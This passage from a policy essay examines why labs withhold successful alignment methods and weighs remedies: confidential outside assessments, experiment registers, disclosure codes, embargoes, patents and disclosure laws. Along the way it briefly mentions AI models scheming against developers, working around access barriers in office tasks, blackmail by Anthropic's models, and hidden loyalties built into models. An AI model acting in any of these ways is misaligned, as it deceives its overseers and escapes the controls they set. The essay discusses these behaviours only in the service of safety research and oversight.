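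Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

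The critics seem to be right that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. But OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought the programme plausibly meets this weaker promise. He was glad it existed and considered the partners credible, but said it didn't amount to what Altman had offered.

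Giving assessors more access wouldn't necessarily increase public knowledge. METR had unusually deep access at Anthropic, yet readers didn't see most of the evidence it found most informative. An assessor with narrower access but stronger publication rights might add more to the literature.

### The case for confidential access

A redacted assessment is usually better than no disclosure at all. Before these schemes, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some serious risks arise during training or while a company uses a model internally. Only someone inside the company can examine these risks, since no company is likely to publish all its training records.

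Confidential access can also lead to open research. Apollo and OpenAI published studies from their earlier work together. These studies tested OpenAI's training against scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and examined how reinforcement learning affects a model's behaviour.

An assessor could do still more by confirming that a hidden method exists. In the earlier example of the secretive lab, an outsider who saw no publication put the chance of a working method at 19%. If a trusted assessor reported that the lab had a method that passed the assessor's tests, the outsider's estimate would rise to nearly 100%, even without details of how the method worked. Researchers would then stop treating the problem as hopeless. Confirming hidden methods is not the stated purpose of any of the four assessments at OpenAI, and a lab might object that confirmation alone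 would help its rivals.

### What other researchers still cannot do

Other researchers can't use a method just because they know it works. Suppose Apollo concluded that OpenAI's training doesn't encourage subversion. A university team still couldn't repeat that training on an open model, change one part of it, or test whether it fails on a larger model. The team might not even learn which part of the training produced the result. If the method had a flaw that Apollo missed, nobody else outside the company could find it.

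The schemes also concentrate knowledge in a few organisations. METR has examined confidential material from all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, so a blind spot in its approach could affect what the public believes about each of them. METR has some protection against financial pressure. It doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still depends on the companies for access to confidential material.

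Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. An assessment could avoid all these problems and still leave the alignment literature unchanged, since its main purpose is to check one company's claims.

Outsiders can assess open models without the developer's cooperation. METR lists its 2025 assessment of DeepSeek-R1 as done without company involvement. DeepSeek had already published the model's weights, so METR didn't need its permission, and anyone who doubted METR's findings could test the same model. DeepSeek had also described how it trained the model, so other researchers could try the same methods on their own models.

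## Public registers, delayed publication and legal duties

Outside assessors may confirm privately that a lab's alignment method works, but researchers who rely on published work gain nothing until some of that knowledge becomes public. Other fields have rules that make companies disclose information they would rather withhold. Most of these rules are meant to reveal failures, such as a drug that didn't work. If the alignment literature lacks its best methods, it needs rules that make labs disclose successes as well.

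At present, many researchers who find a flaw report it to only one developer or to nobody. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for a standard report form, legal protection for these researchers, and a centre that passes each report to every company the flaw affects. This plan would help companies fix more flaws, but it wouldn't lead them to reveal how they had fixed them.

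### What clinical trial registers reveal

A clinical trial register is a public list in which researchers are supposed to enter each trial before they enrol any patients. An entry describes the treatment and the main outcome the researchers will measure. If they never publish the results, the entry remains, so readers still know how many trials took place. Turner and colleagues needed the FDA's files to find 23 unpublished antidepressant trials, but anyone could have counted them in a complete register.

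Hidden failures prompted much of the demand for registers. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) argued for a complete trial register partly by citing GlaxoSmithKline, which had settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

Medical journals gave researchers the first strong incentive to register clinical trials. From 2005, members of an international committee of editors refused to publish a trial unless its researchers had registered it before enrolling patients, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* A 2007 American law then required sponsors to post results on the register ClinicalTrials.gov, but at first only if the FDA had approved every product in the study for at least one use. A company that abandoned an unapproved drug could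 therefore withhold the results.

Regulations that took effect in January 2017 extended the duty to post trial results to unapproved products. Sponsors must normally post results within a year of collecting the data on the main outcome. To protect commercial secrets, they can delay for up to two more years if they certify that they are still developing an unapproved product. The entry stays public during the delay, so rivals can see what the company is testing but not how well it works. AI labs might accept a similar arrangement for alignment methods.

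DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked whether sponsors reported trial results as the law requires. Sponsors had reported only 41% of results promptly (Cardiac Interventions Today, *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail*, 2020). Late reports raised the total to 64% (InSight+, *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*), so more than a third of the trials had no results on the register. DeVito and colleagues called compliance "poor, and not improving" and thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

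Companies were more likely than universities, hospitals and governments to post results on time, and the US government was the least likely. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because it suggests that a large company can meet a clear reporting duty even when it has commercial reasons not to.

The law also doesn't cover early safety trials (phase 1) or studies that only observe patients, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1,468 trials by these universities lacked results on the American register in October 2020. The law required disclosure for only four of these trials, though this was probably an underestimate because a court had just extended the law to older trials.

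Even an incomplete register makes it possible to measure how often results go unreported. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted results on the register for 46%. Within five years, they had reported results somewhere, usually in a journal, for 81%. Nobody can calculate a reporting rate for alignment methods, because no list of attempts exists.

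### A register of alignment experiments

A register for alignment could record what a lab tried and what happened without giving the recipe. An entry might look like this one, in which all the details are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | 12 January 2027, before the experiment began |
| Question | Can a change to post-training stop a model from working around access barriers in office tasks, without making it refuse ordinary work? |
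| Main outcome | Share of 2,000 new test tasks in which the model tries to get around a barrier |
| Result (due 12 July 2027) | Attempts fell from 40% to 6%, and refusals of ordinary work rose from 2% to 3% |
| Outside check | An independent assessor reran the test |
| Method | Withheld for commercial reasons until 12 July 2028 |

A university researcher who read this entry couldn't reproduce the method, but she would know that post-training can largely solve the problem. She would have good reason to keep working on it despite a run of disappointing papers, or she might choose another problem and wait for the method to be published.

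A register entry would be useful even if the lab left the result blank. In the earlier example of the secretive lab, knowing that it had tried the method raised the chance of a hidden success from 19% to 40%. A register would remove the kind of doubt Dye described.

The hardest part of designing such a register is deciding which experiments belong in it. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers produced 1,601 methods for ten problems, and a large lab could produce far more. One answer is to leave out small early experiments, as American law does with phase 1 trials, and require an entry once a lab uses a method in its main training. The register would then include most of the important successes but miss most failures, since labs seldom keep failed methods in their main training. As a result, readers would overestimate how often alignment methods work.

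Rivals can also learn something from a register entry that omits the method. OpenAI's charts for o1 didn't explain how the model was trained, but they prompted several teams to try to reproduce it. To avoid giving such hints, a lab might register a question as vague as "Can we make post-training more reliable?", so the register would need someone to reject entries like that.

Enforcing a register is a bigger problem. Drug companies need the FDA's approval, and medical researchers want to publish in leading journals, but an AI lab can sell a model without either. A voluntary register would probably attract mostly methods that labs already planned to publish.

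### The Epistemic Code

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a broader set of rules, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Its eight principles include reporting failures, having independent teams check major claims, and keeping a list of known uncertainties. The code is meant to make safety claims easier to check, not to certify that a model is safe.

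It has a "disclosure ladder" for material that researchers don't want to publish in full:

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, weights or attack details, and a record of why |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who will repeat or attack the work |
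| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material itself later |

The duties also increase with the stakes. Exploratory work (T0) mainly requires researchers to label guesses as guesses. Ordinary research claims (T1) require an analysis plan, full reporting and the materials to repeat the work. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures (T2) also needs an independent replication or a hostile test. Claims that justify releasing a model or making a policy (T3) have to meet all eight principles, with exceptions only for documented information hazards.

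OpenAI's figures on how often GPT-6 Astra tried to get around barriers would probably belong in the top tier if OpenAI used them to justify the release. To meet the code's transparency standard without publishing details of the training, OpenAI would have to list what it was withholding and why, offer outsiders some access, and say when it would reconsider. Readers of the system card would then know much more about what was missing.

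#### The comparison with drug companies

Navaie defends this compromise by pointing out that drug companies don't publish synthesis routes but do publish trial plans and data on side effects. The code likewise calls for the evidence for a claim but not the means of producing the result.

This works well for a doctor, who needs to know whether a drug is safe but never has to make it. An alignment researcher, like a rival chemist, wants to reproduce the method, change one part and see whether it still works. The comparison also leaves out patents, which require drug companies to explain how to make the compounds they claim.

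The code would reveal some hidden successes, especially at level L3, where researchers announce a method before they release it. But its duties begin when someone makes a research claim, so there is no claim to check if a lab finds an excellent method and uses it without saying so.

The code's procedure for approving restrictions is also poorly suited to commercial secrets. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer must record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, and when to reconsider the restriction. Its members sign a public log. Navaie says that a missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction, but a lab that fears only its competitors has no misuse to describe. Either the committee would have to refuse, or the lab would have to present a commercial worry as a safety one. The non-profit Partnership on AI has warned that a company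 might claim to publish responsibly when it is really protecting its intellectual property.

#### The pilot of ten papers

Navaie tested part of the argument on ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail.

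Ten papers can't establish a precise rate. When a survey finds no cases at all, the upper end of the 95% range that Navaie uses is:

upper limit = *z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²) = 3.84 ÷ (10 + 3.84) = 27.8%

Here *n* is the number of papers and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for a 95% range. The true share of papers with independent verification could therefore be more than a quarter, even if the ten papers were a fair sample. Navaie plans to examine at least 30 papers. If none of those had it either, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

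Navaie was also the only person to score the papers, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The full study will use two readers. Even then, a method that dozens of teams later reproduced could count as unverified, because a new paper can't cite replications that haven't happened yet.

A separate audit of eight influential papers had a second reader score three of them, and the two readers agreed on 83% of the scores. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages for three of the four groups are between 0.75 and 1 out of 2. A score of 1 means the original team checked its own work well, so these averages are consistent with a shortage of outside checks.

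#### Who would adopt it first

If only one lab adopted the code, it would have to do documentation and hostile testing that its rivals did not. Navaie suggests three ways to avoid this first-mover disadvantage. Conferences and journals could require the code for major safety claims. Funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results. Regulators could write similar duties into rules and government purchasing contracts.

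The first two measures would influence universities more than frontier labs, which can post research on their own websites and pay for it themselves. A government that bought models only from companies that followed the code would have more influence over frontier labs. Navaie accepts that none of these measures removes the disadvantage for a lab that competes purely on capability.

### Embargoes with a fixed end date

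The Partnership on AI distinguishes several kinds of delayed publication. In a "timed release", researchers announce the publication date in advance. In an "evented release", they wait for an outside event, such as another group getting close to the same result. They may instead promise only to review the decision on a certain date.

If a lab withholds a method for commercial reasons, waiting until rivals get close lets it keep its whole lead, and it never has to publish if nobody does. A promise to review the decision is no safer. With a timed release, outsiders know at once that the method exists, and they have a date after which they can complain if the lab hasn't published it.

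The earlier example of a lab's publishing decision can show which methods a voluntary embargo would bring out. A paper was worth $4 million to the lab after costs, and each month's lead was worth $2 million. The lab would publish immediately only if rivals needed less than two months to find the method themselves. With a six-month embargo, it keeps the first six months of its lead and loses only what remains:

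loss from publishing = $2 million × (months rivals need − 6)

The lab now publishes any method that rivals would need less than eight months to find. Revealing a method that would take them a year would still cost the lab $12 million, so it keeps that method secret. With a ten-month embargo, the lab would break even on publishing it, but outsiders would wait longer for everything else. This calculation also assumes that a paper is worth as much after the delay, which is optimistic in a field that moves this quickly.

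Under voluntary embargoes, labs would therefore release many middling methods and withhold some of the best. A compulsory embargo could cover those too, but only if someone outside the lab knew they existed. Combining embargoes with a register would solve much of this problem, since each entry would have its own release date.

### Patents as disclosure in return for protection

A patent reveals more than a register entry does, because the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The patent's exclusive rights usually last 20 years from filing.

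Labs would have difficulty proving that a rival had copied a training method, and American courts also limit what labs can patent. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court ruled that merely applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. Labs can still patent a real improvement in machine learning, but Anthropic's remedy for blackmail by its models relied heavily on well-chosen examples, and a lab might have trouble convincing a court that these were an invention.

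A patent also wouldn't necessarily let academics use the method. American law has a very narrow exception for research, and in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) the Federal Circuit held that a university could not rely on its non-profit status to claim it. A lab could grant free licences for safety research, as Volvo did for its safety belt, but a lab willing to do that could publish the method in a paper instead.

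### Feedback on how published methods perform

Outside researchers usually test their methods on open models and seldom learn whether the results hold on labs' private models. *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research* (Necula, 2026) proposes that labs routinely report what they find when they apply outside methods to their own models. Necula thinks a fairly small effort by the labs would help outsiders choose their projects.

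Such reports could reveal hidden successes indirectly. Suppose a published method cuts the rate of flattering but false answers from 30% to 12% on an open model, but only from 5% to 4% on a lab's private model. The method adds little to the private model, which suggests that the lab may already have something better, although a more capable model might make fewer such errors anyway.

A lab could still choose which results to report. If it withheld results for the outside methods that helped most and reported only the disappointing ones, readers would conclude that academic methods fail on advanced models, and the reports would worsen the bias they were meant to correct. To prevent this, an outside group could select the methods in advance, perhaps by lottery, which is how Navaie would choose claims for independent verification.

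OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that when the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it recorded which of its outside assessors' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggests that interpretability researchers could send code to a lab, which would run it on private models and return the results. Researchers could then investigate their own questions, but they still wouldn't learn how the lab had trained the models.

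In a related proposal, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish safety results from before and after they add safeguards, because either set can mislead without the other. If a model helps with 60% of dangerous requests before the safeguards and 2% after, readers learn that the safeguards work very well, but they may not learn whether the drop came from training or from a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers.

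### Total research transparency

The most ambitious proposal would abolish most research secrets. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, makes it in *Plan A*, its recommendations for how the United States should handle the arrival of superintelligence. Under the plan, the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together and let each other see all the research. If one side objected to something the other was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

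Under the plan Cotra describes, anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

Releasing a lab's code and other internal material would reveal both hidden successes and hidden failures. An outside team that got poor results from a method could also compare its code with the lab's and find the detail missing from the paper. The volume of material would be enormous and some know-how would remain unwritten, but outsiders could ask about anything they didn't understand.

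Cotra mainly argues that transparency would make AI much easier to govern. Once researchers agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check whether a company was using it. Rules wouldn't have to anticipate every trick, because experts at competing companies could point out when someone was evading a rule's purpose. A company would also find it much harder to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that a government relied on.

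She concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She thinks the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside audits, but that such a system could achieve a lot.

Full openness could discourage firms from doing research. Arora and colleagues found that firms tend to do less of it when rivals use their findings. Slower capabilities research might be welcome under *Plan A*, but governments would probably have to pay for more of the alignment research. Full openness would also show attackers exactly how developers had built their defences.

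*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) sets a more modest goal for outside investigations, which is to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind each conclusion. METR tried to do this when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. It described its methods in an appendix but didn't release its prompts or code.

Cotra's essay also suggests that vague publications hold back labs as well as universities, which gives labs their own reason to want fuller publication. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, and an attempt to do so proved very difficult in practice, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. Cotra often talks to company researchers who read rival labs' papers, system cards and risk reports for ideas about alignment training, but these documents usually lack the detail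 they need.

### What the law requires

Current laws require much more disclosure about risks than about the methods that reduce them. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that they must also send the state a quarterly summary about internal use. None of these duties requires a lab to publish a training recipe.

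SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it, and a successful, commercially useful method that a lab keeps hidden fits that description almost exactly. The developer must describe the nature of a redaction and the reason for it as far as these concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers might therefore learn that a lab had removed something, but they probably wouldn't learn that it was an unusually good method.

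The law defines a frontier model as one that needed more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer, so those models may fall outside the definition if he counted operations as the law does. Unpublished methods that let a lab train models with fewer operations could thus reduce what it has to disclose about those models.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering methods. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document their training techniques, main design choices and the reasons for those choices. For models that pose a "systemic risk", the documentation must also cover alignment and fine-tuning where relevant. But companies only have to give this material to regulators on request, and regulators must keep trade secrets confidential. The public gets a summary of the training content.

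These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator could now learn about a successful method that a developer has withheld, but couldn't publish how it works.

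The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send regulators detailed reports on their riskiest models. The companies publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information.

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what companies should disclose about models they use internally. They suggest that companies describe which safety measures these models have, how they tested the measures and how the models score on tests for misalignment. The public would see general summaries, while auditors and regulators would receive the sensitive details. The public would therefore learn more about whether safeguards work, but little about how to build them.

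### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Reader | Content | Delay | Effect on the bias | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw reporting | Affected developers, then the public | What went wrong | Time for a fix | Reveals failures only | Fixes stay secret |
| Register of experiments | Everyone | Question and result | Result by a set date, recipe later or never | Reveals that successes exist | Labs have little reason to join |
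| Epistemic Code | Everyone, or vetted outsiders | Evidence for a claim | Depends on the ladder level | Reveals failures and some successes | No duty without a public claim |
| Timed embargo | Everyone | Full method | Fixed in advance | Shortens the gap | The best methods may stay out |
| Patent | Everyone | Reproducible description | Usually 18 months from filing | Reveals successes, with recipes | Copying is hard to prove, and research use may infringe |
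| Feedback on outside methods | Everyone | Results on private models | Short | Hints at successes | Labs may report selectively |
| Safety results before and after protections | Everyone | Size of the improvement | Until the model's release | Reveals that successes exist | Cause of the improvement may stay unclear |
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Nearly all research | None | Removes most of it | Loss of intellectual property and of the American lead |
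| SB 53 | The public and the state | Risks and safeguards | At release, or quarterly for internal use | Little | Trade-secret redactions |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Mainly regulators | Risks and some training methods | On request, or at release | Little for public readers | Confidentiality |
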